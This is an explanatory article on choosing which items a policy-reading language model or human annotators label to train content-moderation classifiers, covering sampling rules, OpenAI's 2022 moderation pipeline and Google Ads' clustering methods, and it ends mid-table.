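# Choosing which content a large policy-reading model labels to train moderation classifiers

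## Why random traffic wastes labels, and the basic ways to choose better

Content moderation means deciding which posts, adverts, messages or model outputs break a platform's rules. On a large service, software makes most of the first decisions, usually with a classifier, a model that scores an item from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break a given policy. A classifier learns from labelled examples. People used to supply the labels, but a service can now also get them from a policy-reading model, a large language model that reads a content policy and an item and returns a verdict. Running such a model on all traffic costs too much, so the service uses it to label a limited number of items, trains a small, fast student classifier on those labels, and runs the student on everything.

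Choosing items at random from traffic works badly because violations are rare. OpenAI's moderation team found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017% (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*). Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, described the same problem for a class that covers 1 text in 1,000. With a budget of 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no positive examples (the chance works out at about 61%). Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, met the problem in advertising, where brands want to keep their adverts away from hate speech and pornography.

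### The loop and what a round costs

The system has three parts: a pool of unlabelled items, here mostly logged traffic; a labeller, which may be a policy-reading model, a crowd worker or an expert; and a student classifier that learns from the labels. In each round, the current student scores every item in the pool, a selection rule picks as many items as the labelling budget allows, the labeller judges them, and the operator retrains the student on all the labels gathered so far. This process is called active learning. Lewis and Gale described the same loop at AT&T Bell Laboratories, apart from the identity of the labeller.

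Leaving retraining aside, a round costs

cost = (pool size × cost of scoring one item) + (labelling budget × cost of one label)

Suppose a harm occurs once in 10,000 items, so a pool of 1,000,000 items contains 100 violations. Scoring an item with the student costs $0.00001 and labeling one costs $0.01. Both prices are invented for this example.

| What the operator labels | Cost of the round | Violations found | Cost per violation |
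|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random items | $100 | about 1 | about $100 |
| 10,000 items picked by a selector that catches 80 of the 100 violations | $110 | 80 | about $1.40 |
| All 1,000,000 items | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |

Scoring the whole pool adds $10 to the cost and raises the yield from 1 violation to 80. Labelling everything finds every violation, but the cost per violation is the same as with random sampling, because nearly all the money is still spent on harmless items.

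Enrichment measures the gain as the share of violations among the chosen items divided by their share in a random sample. Here it is 80 in 10,000 divided by 1 in 10,000, or 80. With a budget of one hundredth of the pool, even a perfect selector could reach only 100, because the pool contains only 100 violations. An enrichment of 80 is therefore excellent here but would be mediocre if the operator labelled only one item in 10,000, so the figure should be reported with the labelled fraction.

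The selector also misses 20 violations. They are among the 990,000 unlabelled items, at a rate of about 1 in 50,000, and nothing in the labelled batch reveals them. Missing them does the student little harm if they are a random fifth of all violations. But if they share a trait that keeps their scores low, the student has a coverage gap, and the loop has no built-in way to close it.

Labelling errors are another reason to select, besides price. Suppose the labeller wrongly flags 1 harmless item in 100, again an invented figure. The random batch would then contain about 100 false violations and one real one, and no classifier could learn the policy from that. The selected batch would contain about 99 false violations and 80 real ones, which is poor but usable. The figure of 99 is somewhat optimistic, since a selector tends to pick the harmless items that are hardest to judge. Labelling the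 whole pool would give about 10,000 false violations and 100 real ones, so even an operator who could afford to do that would have reason to select.

The scoring cost looks negligible for a million items, but for a billion it is $10,000, a hundred times the labelling bill in the example. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* points out that the computation for many selection methods grows linearly or even quadratically with the size of the pool, and proposes considering only the nearest neighbours of items that already have labels. This saves a great deal of computation but makes it harder to find violations unlike any labelled so far. In some moderation settings, a student model already runs on all traffic, so a cheaper option is to keep the scores it produces.

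### Uncertainty sampling

The best-known selection rule picks the items that the classifier is least sure how to classify. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) gives three ways to measure this uncertainty. In these measures, P(y | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to class y for item x, and y₁ and y₂ are the most and second most probable classes.

- Least confidence picks the item with the largest 1 − P(y₁ | x).
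- Margin picks the item with the smallest P(y₁ | x) − P(y₂ | x).
- Entropy picks the item with the largest −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x), summed over all classes.

For a yes/no classifier, least confidence, margin and entropy rank items identically. Let p be the probability of a violation and d = |p − 0.5|. The more probable class has probability 0.5 + d and the other has 0.5 − d, so least confidence is 0.5 − d and margin is 2d. Entropy peaks at d = 0 and falls steadily as d grows. All three rules therefore pick the item with the smallest d, which is the one scored nearest 0.5. For example, an item at p = 0.6 has least confidence 0.4, margin 0.2 and entropy 0.97 bits, while an item at p = 0.9 has 0.1, 0.8 and 0.47 bits, so all three rules pick the first item.

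With more than two classes, the rules can select different items. Suppose a policy has the outcomes allow, restrict and remove, and one item has probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 while another has 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Margin selects the first item, because its top two outcomes tie. Least confidence and entropy select the second. Settles found the empirical comparisons mixed and suggested that the best measure may depend on the application. Most moderation classifiers give a separate yes/no score for each policy, so the choice of formula matters little for them.

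Settles uses an idealised case to show why doubtful items teach more. Items lie along a line, everything to the right of an unknown threshold is a violation, and labels are never wrong. Getting the error below ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels if the items are chosen at random. A learner that chooses its items can do a binary search, in which it labels the middle item, discards the half whose labels now follow, and repeats. That takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels, so an error of one in a thousand needs roughly ten labels instead of roughly a thousand. Real text does not fall along a line and real labels contain mistakes, and Settles acknowledges that the theory for realistic cases is much weaker.

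Lewis and Gale tested the rule on titles from the AP newswire, using 319,463 for training and 51,991 for testing. They defined ten topics, each covering between 0.07% and 0.49% of the training titles. Every run began with three positive examples and added four labelled titles in each of 249 rounds, for 999 labels in total. During the experiment, the labels came from the newswire's own keywords instead of from a person. The scores below are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged titles that belong to the topic) and recall (the share of the topic's titles that the classifier flags) into one figure with a maximum of 1.

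| Topic | Share of training titles | 999 labels, uncertainty sampling | 999 labels, highest scores | All 319,463 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boxoffice | 0.10% | 0.700 | 0.481 | 0.647 |
| burma | 0.16% | 0.653 | 0.201 | 0.464 |
| quayle | 0.25% | 0.386 | 0.140 | 0.493 |
| tickertalk | 0.07% | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.047 |

In most cases random sampling needed 100,000 or more titles to reach the level that uncertainty sampling reached with fewer than 1,000, and in some the ratio was 500 to 1. The 500-to-1 figure has been repeated for years but deserves some caution, because part of the saving comes from a weak baseline. For six of the ten topics, training on the 999 chosen labels gave better results than training on the full set, which contains them. Lewis and Gale took this as a sign that their training method used large sets badly, probably because of feature selection. The comparison also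 leaves out the labels needed to find the three starting examples. For a topic with a frequency of 0.1%, finding three titles by random labelling takes about 3,000 labels on average, three times as many as the whole run used.

Later results are mostly favourable but less dramatic. In a demonstration by Settles, a classifier was trained to tell baseball posts from hockey posts. After 30 labels, it reached 81% accuracy with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random sampling. The two classes were equal in size, so the result has little bearing on rare harms. Settles also reports studies in which active learning needed more labels than random sampling, and acknowledges that publication bias may make active learning look more effective than it is.

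### High scores, variety and chance

High-score sampling takes the items that the current classifier rates most likely to be violations. Lewis and Gale called it relevance sampling, after the practice in search engines of asking users to judge the top results. It is attractive for rare harms because it looks where violations are already known to be, but it finds more of the same. Lewis and Gale objected that it works less well as the classifier improves and tends to select redundant examples. Once the classifier recognises a common insult, a thousand more instances of it add almost nothing. In their experiment, high-score sampling lost to uncertainty sampling on all ten topics, though by less on the rarer ones. It can also catch confident mistakes that uncertainty sampling would pass over, such as a harmless item with a score of 0.98.

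At low prevalence the two rules can also pick the same items. If the student scores every item in the pool below 0.5, as it may well do after training on very few violations, the items nearest 0.5 are the ones with the highest scores. The distinction matters only once the student scores a fair number of items above 0.5. Lewis and Gale took half of each batch from just above 0.5 and half from just below, partly to avoid filling a batch with exact duplicates.

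Methods that pick items one by one are generally prone to selecting duplicates and near-duplicates. The hundred most uncertain items may be a hundred copies of one spam template, and once the labeller has judged the first, the rest add little. Settles cites work in which standard rules, applied naively to whole batches, often did much worse than random sampling. Diversity sampling addresses this by choosing items that differ from one another. The usual method turns each item into an embedding, a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. It then clusters the embeddings and takes a few items from each cluster. Another version repeatedly picks the item farthest from everything already labelled. Both can find kinds of violation missing from the student's training data, because neither depends on the student's score. However, diversity sampling does not favour violations. Harmless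 traffic is very varied, so a budget spread evenly over that variety goes mostly on harmless content such as recipes and football. Diversity sampling may also miss a violation that closely resembles harmless text, because the violation can fall inside a large harmless cluster.

One refinement from the general literature fits moderation poorly. An uncertain item may be unlike anything else in the pool, in which case its label doesn't help classify other items. Settles describes a correction that multiplies an item's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool, with the similarity raised to a power that sets how much it counts. This suits an operator who wants good accuracy on typical items. But a rare harm may have few similar items in the pool because it is rare, and the correction would then lower its priority along with that of the irrelevant oddities.

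The random slice is the part of the budget that goes to items drawn at random, whatever their score. It is nearly useless for finding violations, since 1,000 random labels in the worked example would include one only about one time in ten. It is useful for measurement because the other rules select a distorted mix of items, tied (as Settles notes) to the model that selected them, and the share of violations in that mix doesn't directly measure the share in traffic. Lewis and Gale noted that an operator using their method couldn't estimate the classifier's effectiveness from the labels it gathered, and so was unsure when to stop. A random slice gives an unbiased but coarse estimate. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 100,000 random labels to see ten violations, and an estimate based on ten has a standard error of nearly a third of its value. The slice is much better at showing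 the student ordinary harmless traffic, which it would rarely see if trained only on borderline cases.

### The first classifier

Every rule that relies on scores needs a student whose scores carry some information. In the cold start stage, there are too few labelled violations to train one. Settles's example of items on a line shows why this is a problem. Suppose the violations occupy a narrow band, one ten-thousandth of the line's length, instead of everything beyond a threshold. Labelling an item as harmless then doesn't show which direction to search. Finding the band may take on the order of 10,000 labels, after which binary search can locate both edges with a few dozen more.

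A real student in this position has trained on thousands of harmless items and perhaps one violation. It scores a harm it hasn't seen near 0, like everything else, so uncertainty sampling passes over that harm and uses the label budget on whatever harmless items happen to look odd. Yuan and colleagues showed in 2020 that the method fails from a cold start, according to *Learning Word-Level Explanations of Text Reuse in Latin Literature with Little Annotation* (2026). A classifier trained on a handful of examples can even do so badly that reversing its predictions would improve them, according to the blog post *active learning for positive examples* (2013), although its writer could not find the paper behind the claim. In Lewis and Gale's runs, starting with three unrepresentative examples considerably delayed the sampler in finding any more.

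(The term has a second meaning. In *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) a cold start means retraining the model from random weights in every round, whatever the number of labels.)

A first classifier only has to rank violations higher than chance would, and there are several ways to get one. Lewis and Gale suggested building it from words that a knowledgeable person associates with the class. In *Why label when you can search?* (2010), Attenberg and Provost proposed having people search for examples of the rare class, arguing that active learning can be ineffective when the imbalance is extreme. The study of Latin text reuse trains its first model on synthetic pairs, which are correct by construction, before anyone annotates a real one. *LAUD* (2025) starts the loop with an off-the-shelf language model because a random start tends to give an imbalanced first set.

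For moderation, that last remedy solves only part of the problem. A policy-reading model can label from the first day without training examples because it works from the written policy. But if the operator gives it 10,000 random items at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, it will still find only about one violation. The operator needs a way other than the labeller to get more violations into the batch.

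### Language models as labellers and generators

*From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys how language models are used in the active learning loop, which it divides into five steps: initialise, query, annotate, train and terminate. A language model can label or write the first set of examples. It can then choose items from the pool, either by scoring them or by picking them directly, or write items that the pool does not contain. It can also replace the human annotator, wholly or in part. In many of these designs the student is still a separate, smaller model, and the survey treats the selective transfer of knowledge from a large model to a small one as a separate branch.

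Generating examples to label revives an idea that text researchers had given up. In early theory, the learning algorithm constructed artificial examples for a teacher to label. Lewis and Gale set this aside because text made by the learning algorithms of their day would probably have been unreadable, and Settles recounts an experiment with handwritten characters in which many of the generated images contained no recognisable symbol. Selecting examples from a pool became standard partly because the pool held real text. Language models can write readable text on request, including kinds that hardly ever appear in traffic, but this text may not resemble what real offenders write.

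Using a language model as the labeller lowers the price of a label, but the price then varies with the number of tokens (word fragments) the model reads and writes. A policy-reading model therefore costs more to run on a long thread than on a short comment, and more when it explains its verdict in writing. Xia and colleagues conclude that the budget is better stated in money than in items. The labels can also be surprisingly good. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) reports a finding by Zhang and colleagues that task-specific models trained on a few hundred labels from a language model could outperform the model that supplied them.

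The errors are harder to plan for. Xia and colleagues report that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the labels, and that language models carry biases from their training data. A person's mistakes are partly random, and a second annotator may catch them. But a policy-reading model that misreads a clause is likely to misread it in every similar item, and the student will learn the misreading as if it were the policy. The survey singles out the case where language models label text written by language models. The labels may then reinforce the model's own tendencies, and measured performance may look better than it is.

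## OpenAI's 2022 pipeline: random, high-scoring and uncertain samples together

OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service that developers use to check text for harmful content, has the best-documented early production pipeline. Markov and colleagues first described the pipeline in 2022. Its student classifier was a lightweight GPT model with eight outputs, one per category. The five broad categories were sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three were severe subtypes: sexual content involving minors, extremely graphic violence, and hate that threatens or calls for violence ("threatening hate").

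Outside human annotators labelled the content using written instructions, and OpenAI's own auditors checked samples of their work. The team held regular sessions on borderline cases and on items where annotators and auditors disagreed, and rewrote the instructions accordingly.

A policy-reading model can now replace the annotators. In OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), policy experts label a small set of examples, GPT-4 labels the same set from the policy text without seeing their answers, and the experts clarify the policy where the labels differ. GPT-4's labels can then train a much smaller model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents open-weight policy-reading models that give their reasoning along with the verdict. It also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models, which is a reason besides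 cost to keep a student classifier.

OpenAI's own pipeline still uses human labellers, however. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists expert annotation among the sources of its moderation model's training set, along with active learning, real-world data and targeted synthetic data. The selection steps work the same way whether people or a model label the content.

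### From raw traffic to a batch

In the first stage, OpenAI draws a large random sample of production traffic, masks personal information, and scores every item with the latest classifier. It trains only on data from customers who have consented, and customers can opt out. A harm that occurs mainly among customers who opted out may therefore be underrepresented in the pool.

In the second stage, three samplers pick from the scored pool in parallel. The random sampler ignores the scores, so its part of the training data keeps the mix of real traffic. The threshold sampler picks at random among the items that score above a set value in each category. If the threshold is 0.7, an item at 0.75 has the same chance as one at 0.99, so the most blatant violations are less likely to fill the batch than under the high-score sampling that Lewis and Gale tested, which took the top of the ranking. The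 uncertainty sampler picks the items that score nearest 0.5 in each category.

Some invented examples show why a team might want all three samplers. Only the random sampler could select a threat in coded language that scores 0.02. A programmer's question about killing a child process may score 0.97 for violence, and the threshold sampler can send it to a labeller who corrects the mistake. A news commentary that quotes a hateful slogan may score 0.52. OpenAI's policy allows such quotation, so a label from the uncertainty sampler would help the student learn the boundary between allowed and prohibited content. Uncertainty sampling assumes that a score of 0.5 reflects real doubt. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the later model's scores were calibrated to reflect actual probabilities, but Markov and colleagues make no such claim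 for the earlier model.

The third stage pools the samplers' picks and thins them out by metadata, meaning recorded facts about each item. Each group of items with the same metadata has a sampling weight proportional to the square root of its size. Markov and colleagues do not name the metadata, so suppose it is the customer that sent the text. If one customer has 10,000 candidate items, another has 100, and the batch has 110 places, the first customer gets about 100 places and the second about 10.

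| Rule for sharing 110 places | Customer with 10,000 items | Customer with 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the count | 109 | 1 |
| In proportion to the square root of the count | 100 | 10 |
| Equal shares | 55 | 55 |

The square roots are 100 and 10, so the large customer gets ten times as many places as the small one instead of a hundred times as many. An item from the small customer has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, against 1 in 100 for an item from the large one. The rule keeps a single busy source from swamping the batch without pretending that every source matters equally. (This takes the weight as belonging to the whole group, which the description leaves open. If each item carried the weight, the large customer would get 99.9% of the places, the opposite of the diversity that the team wanted.)

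Markov and colleagues wanted some of their data to match real traffic, but they applied the weights to the samples from all the strategies together. As a result, small groups are overrepresented even among the randomly drawn items. To estimate prevalence from the random samples, a team would have to leave them out of the weighting, or record each item's chance of selection and correct for it.

OpenAI also adjusted the mix of samplers over time as traffic and priority categories changed. The paper doesn't report each sampler's share or the thresholds, so another team can copy the design but not the settings.

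### The experiment

Markov and colleagues tested the pipeline by running it twice, once with their selection strategy and once with random sampling. Both runs began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and went through three rounds. In each round they trained a classifier on the labels gathered so far, tested it on about 5,500 validation items from production traffic, and used it to score 500,000 production items. They then had about 2,000 of the scored items labelled, so each run added about 6,000 labels in total.

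The table gives the share of labelled items that fell into each category. Its last two columns convert those shares into approximate counts for 6,000 labels. An item can belong to several categories.

| Category | Random sampling | OpenAI's strategy | Ratio | Count, random | Count, strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 | 89 | 1,532 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 | 10 | 185 |
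| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 | 29 | 595 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 | 33 | 385 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 | 5 | 111 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 | 14 | 145 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 | 2 | 40 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 | 15 | 256 |
| Any violation | 3.4% | about 40% | about 12 | 206 | 2,428 |

For threatening hate, the same labelling budget yields about 40 examples instead of about 2. Even 40 is a small training set, but a classifier can learn little from 2. Finding 40 by random sampling would take more than 130,000 labels.

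The selector still missed most of the rare harm. At a prevalence of 0.03%, a pool of 500,000 items contains about 150 cases of threatening hate, and a batch of 2,000 could have held them all. The strategy found about 13 per round, or 9%. A perfect selector would have reached an enrichment of 250 instead of 22. Much of the labelling budget went to more common harms because all eight categories shared one batch. Sexual content alone supplied a quarter of the labelled items. An operator who cares most about one rare category could reserve part of the budget for it, leaving less for the others.

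The random slice accounts for some of the harmless items. Its share of each batch is unknown, but if it was a third, about 59% of the items from the threshold and uncertainty samplers must have been violations, ignoring the metadata weighting.

Enriched batches are also harder on human labellers. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, TIME investigated Sama, a contractor whose workers labelled toxic text for OpenAI. All four workers TIME interviewed described mental scars from the work. Sama put the workload at 70 passages per nine-hour shift. At that pace, a labeller would see two or three violations per shift in a random batch and about 28 in a selected one. Markov and colleagues name no vendor, so Sama's workers may not have labelled for this pipeline, but any human team would see a similar increase. OpenAI gave relief from this burden as one reason to have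 GPT-4 do the labelling.

### Starting from public data

The ratios are more impressive because a first selector trained on public data tends to be poor. Public moderation datasets consist largely of short texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter. OpenAI's traffic was usually much longer and often contained few-shot prompts, in which a user puts several worked examples before the request.

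A separate experiment shows the size of this problem. Markov and colleagues measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when violations rank above harmless items. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored only 0.063 for self-harm on production traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled production items raised it to 0.621. They do not say how they chose the 60,000 items, so the jump is evidence for labelling production traffic, not for any particular way of selecting it.

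OpenAI also improved the early classifier with unlabelled production text, using a method called domain adversarial training. The method adds a second component during training that learns to distinguish public text from production text using the classifier's internal representation of each item. Training also adjusts that representation to make the distinction difficult, so the classifier has to rely on features that work in both settings. With 100,000 unlabelled production items, the self-harm score of the classifier trained on public data rose from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the training set included the 60,000 production labels, the method raised the self-harm score only from 0.621 to 0.632 and slightly lowered the scores for hate and violence.

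This makes the method most useful before the first round, when a better ranking determines which items the labeller sees. A team with a policy-reading model could also use it, because the team faces the same cold start.

### How much of the gain is measurable

Markov and colleagues claim that active learning can improve the underlying model by up to ten times for rare categories. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the strategy finds more violations.

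The main difficulty is the validation set of about 5,500 items. Markov and colleagues say only that the items came from production traffic. If they drew the items at random, the set would contain on average 1.7 cases of threatening hate at the 0.03% rate in the table, or 0.9 at the 0.017% rate they report elsewhere for sampled user prompts. It would contain about five cases of self-harm.

With one violation in the set, AUPRC, calculated in the usual stepwise way, equals 1 divided by that violation's rank. If the violation ranks 50th out of 5,500, the score is 0.02. If a retrained classifier moves it up to 5th, the score rises tenfold to 0.2 because of that one item. A second violation would make the score only slightly more stable.

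The validation set may instead have contained a higher share of violations than ordinary traffic. The comparison between the two runs would then be more reliable, but the scores would not carry over to live traffic, because AUPRC depends on how common violations are. In either case, readers would need the number of violations per category to judge how far to trust the tenfold figure, and Markov and colleagues do not report it.

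OpenAI's researchers trained each model three times with different random seeds in the domain adversarial training experiment, but they describe only one run per strategy in the active-learning comparison. Repeated runs would reduce the effect of chance in training, but they would not solve the problem with the validation set, because every run would be tested on the same one or two items.

The ratio of 22.3 for threatening hate deserves similar caution. It is 0.67 divided by 0.03, and 0.03 has only one significant digit. If the 0.03% comes from the random run's 6,000 labels, it is based on about two items, and a conventional 95% interval for the true enrichment extends from about 6 to more than 150. With the 0.017% figure as the baseline, the ratio would be 39. The ratios for sexual content and violence are much more reliable, because the random run would have found 89 and 29 cases, and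 the twelvefold gain for violations of any kind is more reliable still.

The test set of public text released with the paper doesn't help much in comparing the sampling methods. The finished classifier scored 0.727 on it for threatening hate, but Markov and colleagues don't report a score for the classifier trained on random samples. OpenAI reports that its later model, built on GPT-4o, scores 0.711 for threatening hate and 0.822 for graphic violence, where the earlier classifier scored 0.606. Better base models have evidently not raised scores in every rare category on this test, though small differences may reflect changes in OpenAI's definitions.

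Measuring the gain properly would require far more labels than the experiment used. A random validation set with 50 cases of threatening hate would need about 170,000 items. Human annotators could hardly label that many for one test, but a policy-reading model could do it for about $1,700 at the invented price of one cent per label used earlier. If the model wrongly flagged 1 in 100 harmless items, people would have a manageable 1,750 or so flagged items to check, about 1,700 of them false alarms. The check would still overstate how well the student finds violations, because those the model missed would stay hidden.

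The experiment also can't show which part of the strategy produced the improvement, because Markov and colleagues compared the full strategy with random sampling and never ran the threshold sampler or the uncertainty sampler alone. The two may have picked many of the same items for threatening hate, as they can when a harm is rare, so a simpler pipeline with one score-based sampler might have done as well. Testing this would have taken only about 6,000 labels per additional run.

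The pipeline also lacks diversity sampling. Markov and colleagues did not try it because of limits on computation, and they left more rigorous experiments combining it with uncertainty sampling for later work. The square-root weighting spreads the batch over metadata groups, but it does not distinguish a new kind of threat from the hundredth copy of an old one if both come from the same group. Only about 5% of the training set was in a language other than English, and the weighting could correct that imbalance only if language were part of the metadata.

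### Checking the labels

Selection is of little use if the labels are wrong. Accuracy, here the share of items on which annotator and auditor agree, fails as a check on labels for rare harms because it is high whenever most items are harmless. An annotator who marked every item in a random sample as harmless would miss all the threatening hate but still agree with the auditor on that category 99.97% of the time.

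Markov and colleagues therefore audit each category separately. They draw 10 random items that annotators labelled as violations, to find false alarms, and 10 that the classifier scored above 50%, to look for violations the annotators missed. They then compute the annotators' F1 on these items, treating the auditor's labels as correct.

Suppose the auditor confirms 8 of the 10 items that annotators labelled as violations. Among the 10 high-scoring items, the auditor finds 5 violations. The annotators had caught 3 of these and raised no false alarms. That gives 11 correct flags, 2 false alarms and 2 misses, so precision and recall are both 11/13 and F1 is 0.85. If the annotators had missed one of the violations they caught, F1 would be 0.80. A sample of 20 can expose an annotator who has misunderstood a category, but it is too small to detect modest changes in quality.

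The score also does not estimate the annotators' F1 on ordinary traffic, because the auditors choose the split between the two sources. Its recall component covers only violations that the classifier already scores highly, so if the annotators and the classifier both miss coded threats, the annotators will still score well. Auditing a few items from just below the 50% line would catch some of these cases, but the auditor would have to read more harmless items.

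The team also periodically checks the whole training set for labeling errors. It splits the set in half, trains a classifier on each half, and has each classifier score the other half. Auditors then review a random sample of the items whose label disagrees with the prediction. If more than 30% of the sample is mislabeled, annotators relabel all the items where the two disagree.

This check works better on human mistakes than on those of a policy-reading model. If one annotator mislabels a quotation as hate and others label similar quotations correctly, the classifier's prediction will probably match the majority and flag the odd label. A policy-reading model's mistakes are more uniform, so both halves of the data contain the same error, both classifiers learn it, and no disagreement appears. A person auditing the labels can still find the error, so human audits are more important after the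 switch to a model, even though the labels may look more consistent.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives some idea of how often such a model errs. On the public test set from 2022, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard reach an F1 of 82.9%. In an internal test, where an item counts as correct only if the model judges it correctly under every policy supplied, the larger model scores 46.3% and OpenAI's internal policy-reading model scores 52.2%. The internal test is strict, because a labeller that is right 91% of the time on each of eight independent policies would get all eight right in only 47% of cases. The audit by category would show whether the errors fall on threatening hate or on harassment, which a single overall figure would not.

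A classifier can also learn a wrong rule from correct labels if the mix of examples is skewed. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could flag the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hate, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were violations. To find such cases, they removed words from training examples for as long as the classifier's score stayed at 0.8 or above, which shortened the texts from 722 characters to 16 on average. They estimate that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, and they reviewed the rest by hand.

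Staff who deliberately tried to make the classifier fail found that it also gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of the hateful examples from academic datasets were tweets. The threshold sampler can catch a confident mistake like this if enough harmless posts with hashtags occur in OpenAI's traffic.

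## Google Ads: one ad per cluster, then pairs on either side of the boundary

Google Ads has published two methods that use clustering, which OpenAI's pipeline lacked. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes the cluster-representative method, which assumes that similar ads deserve the same label. A large language model reviews one ad from each cluster, and the rest get the same label. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes the boundary-pair method, which looks for similar ads with different labels and sends them to human experts.

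The methods also differ in which labeller is scarce. The cluster-representative method is limited by the language model, which costs too much to run on every image, whereas the boundary-pair method uses a language model to label ads widely and is limited by the experts' time.

### One review for each group of similar images

Google wants to catch violating ads before they enter the ad auction. Qiao and colleagues tested their method on image ads under one policy, "Non-Family Safe", which restricts nudity, sexual merchandise and sexually suggestive content. Their labeller is a language model that can also process images. Policy experts wrote questions for it, such as whether an image contains sexually suggestive content, and used a small labelled dataset to pick the most effective one. The team then used soft-prompt tuning, which trains a short extra input, unreadable to people, to make the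 model's answers more accurate. Both steps happen only once per policy.

The pipeline starts by gathering suspicious images. Some resemble known violations, meaning that their embeddings lie within a set distance of an image that a person or model has already labelled as violating. Others come from accounts with a history of violations. In some cases the team also includes images that an older, non-LLM model scores above a threshold. That model can be fairly imprecise, because a false alarm at this stage adds only one review.

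Next, the pipeline removes duplicates within the batch, inactive ads, images that already have a label and images that the language model reviewed on earlier days. It then draws a varied sample from the rest by maximal coverage, which picks a limited number of images so that as many others as possible are similar to at least one of them.

Suppose the remaining pool has 600 images: 500 versions of one advert, 40 versions of another, and 60 images that resemble nothing else. With 12 reviews, coverage sampling can review one image from each group of versions and ten of the one-off images, which accounts for 550 of the 600 images. In a random sample of 12, about ten would be versions of the same advert. However, coverage sampling leaves one-off images until last because reviewing one doesn't settle the label of any other image, and in this example 50 of them get no review. A violation is therefore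 more likely to be missed if its maker has not copied it.

The language model then labels the sample, and the pipeline copies each label to near-duplicates in both stored traffic and incoming ads. It uses a similarity lookup, rather than a separate student classifier, to extend a few labels to a lot of traffic, although an operator could also train a student on the copied labels. The next round's search for candidates uses all the labelled images, including those with copied labels.

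### A thousandfold cut and a doubled recall

Qiao and colleagues ran the pipeline on 400 million images from 30 days of ads. The language model reviewed about 400,000 of them, or slightly under 0.1%, which they report as a reduction of more than three orders of magnitude. At the hypothetical price of one cent per label used earlier, labeling would cost about $4,000 instead of $4 million.

They do not report how many images each step removed, and the steps carry very different risks. Skipping an exact duplicate loses almost nothing, but skipping an image because it resembles no known violation, comes from a clean account and has a low score may miss a new kind of violation. If most of the 400 million images were duplicates, the cut lost very little. If most were dropped because they did not look suspicious, the loss depends on how well the pipeline could already recognize violations. The pipeline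 as described has no random sample that could be used to estimate how many it missed.

The claimed doubling of recall is relative to a multimodal model that is not an LLM. The pipeline labelled roughly twice as many images as that model, with higher precision. Assuming that these are images labelled as violations, the count supports the claim, because both systems face the same total number of violations, which cancels out of the ratio of their recalls. For example, if the older model flags 10,000 images with 80% precision and the pipeline flags 20,000 with 85%, they find 8,000 and 17,000 violations, so the pipeline's recall is 2.1 times as high. But the published result doesn't establish the pipeline's actual recall, which in this example would be 85% if the traffic contained 20,000 violations and 8.5% if it contained 200,000.

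Much of the gain seems to come from spreading labels. The number of ads labelled as violations doubled at that step, so without it the pipeline would have flagged roughly as many images as the older model. The precision of the spread labels is therefore important, but Qiao and colleagues don't report it separately. They do report that the pipeline helped remove more than 15% of the violating impressions (showings of an ad to a user) among image ads under this policy. This figure is closer to what Google cares about than a count of images, since an ad can do more harm when more people see it.

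### How errors spread through a cluster

If every image in a cluster should have the same label, copying one image's label to the rest leaves the expected share of errors unchanged but groups the errors in blocks. Suppose 100,000 images form 1,000 clusters of 100, and the labeller is wrong 2% of the time. Reviewing one image per cluster produces about 20 wrong verdicts and therefore about 2,000 wrong labels, the same number expected from reviewing every image. If the labeller's errors were independent, the total from reviewing every image would rarely fall outside the range from 1,900 to 2,100, but with one review per cluster it could easily be 1,500 or 2,500. The total is even less predictable when clusters vary in size, because one mistake about a much-copied advert can produce more wrong labels than hundreds of other mistakes.

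A block of errors is also harder to notice. OpenAI's split-half check for labelling errors would tend to miss it, because both halves of the data would contain copies of the mistake. Keeping each cluster whole when splitting the data would avoid this. But if the operator records where each label came from, correcting one verdict fixes the labels on all 100 images.

In Google's pipeline, an image wrongly labelled "harmless" may be especially likely to keep that label. The thinning step removes images that the language model has already reviewed or that already have a label. So an image that got the wrong label from a near-duplicate would never reach the model, at least as Qiao and colleagues describe the process. Wrongly labelling a harmless image as a violation does less damage to later rounds, because it mainly leads the pipeline to send similar images for review, where the model can clear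 them.

Mixed clusters raise the error rate even when the labeller is perfect. Let q be the fraction of ads in a cluster that are violations. A randomly chosen representative is a violation with probability q, and its label is then wrong for the fraction 1 − q that are harmless. The representative is harmless with probability 1 − q, and its label is then wrong for the fraction q that are violations. The expected fraction of wrong labels is therefore 2q(1 − q).

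| Share of violations in the cluster | Expected errors with one random representative | Errors if every item gets the majority label |
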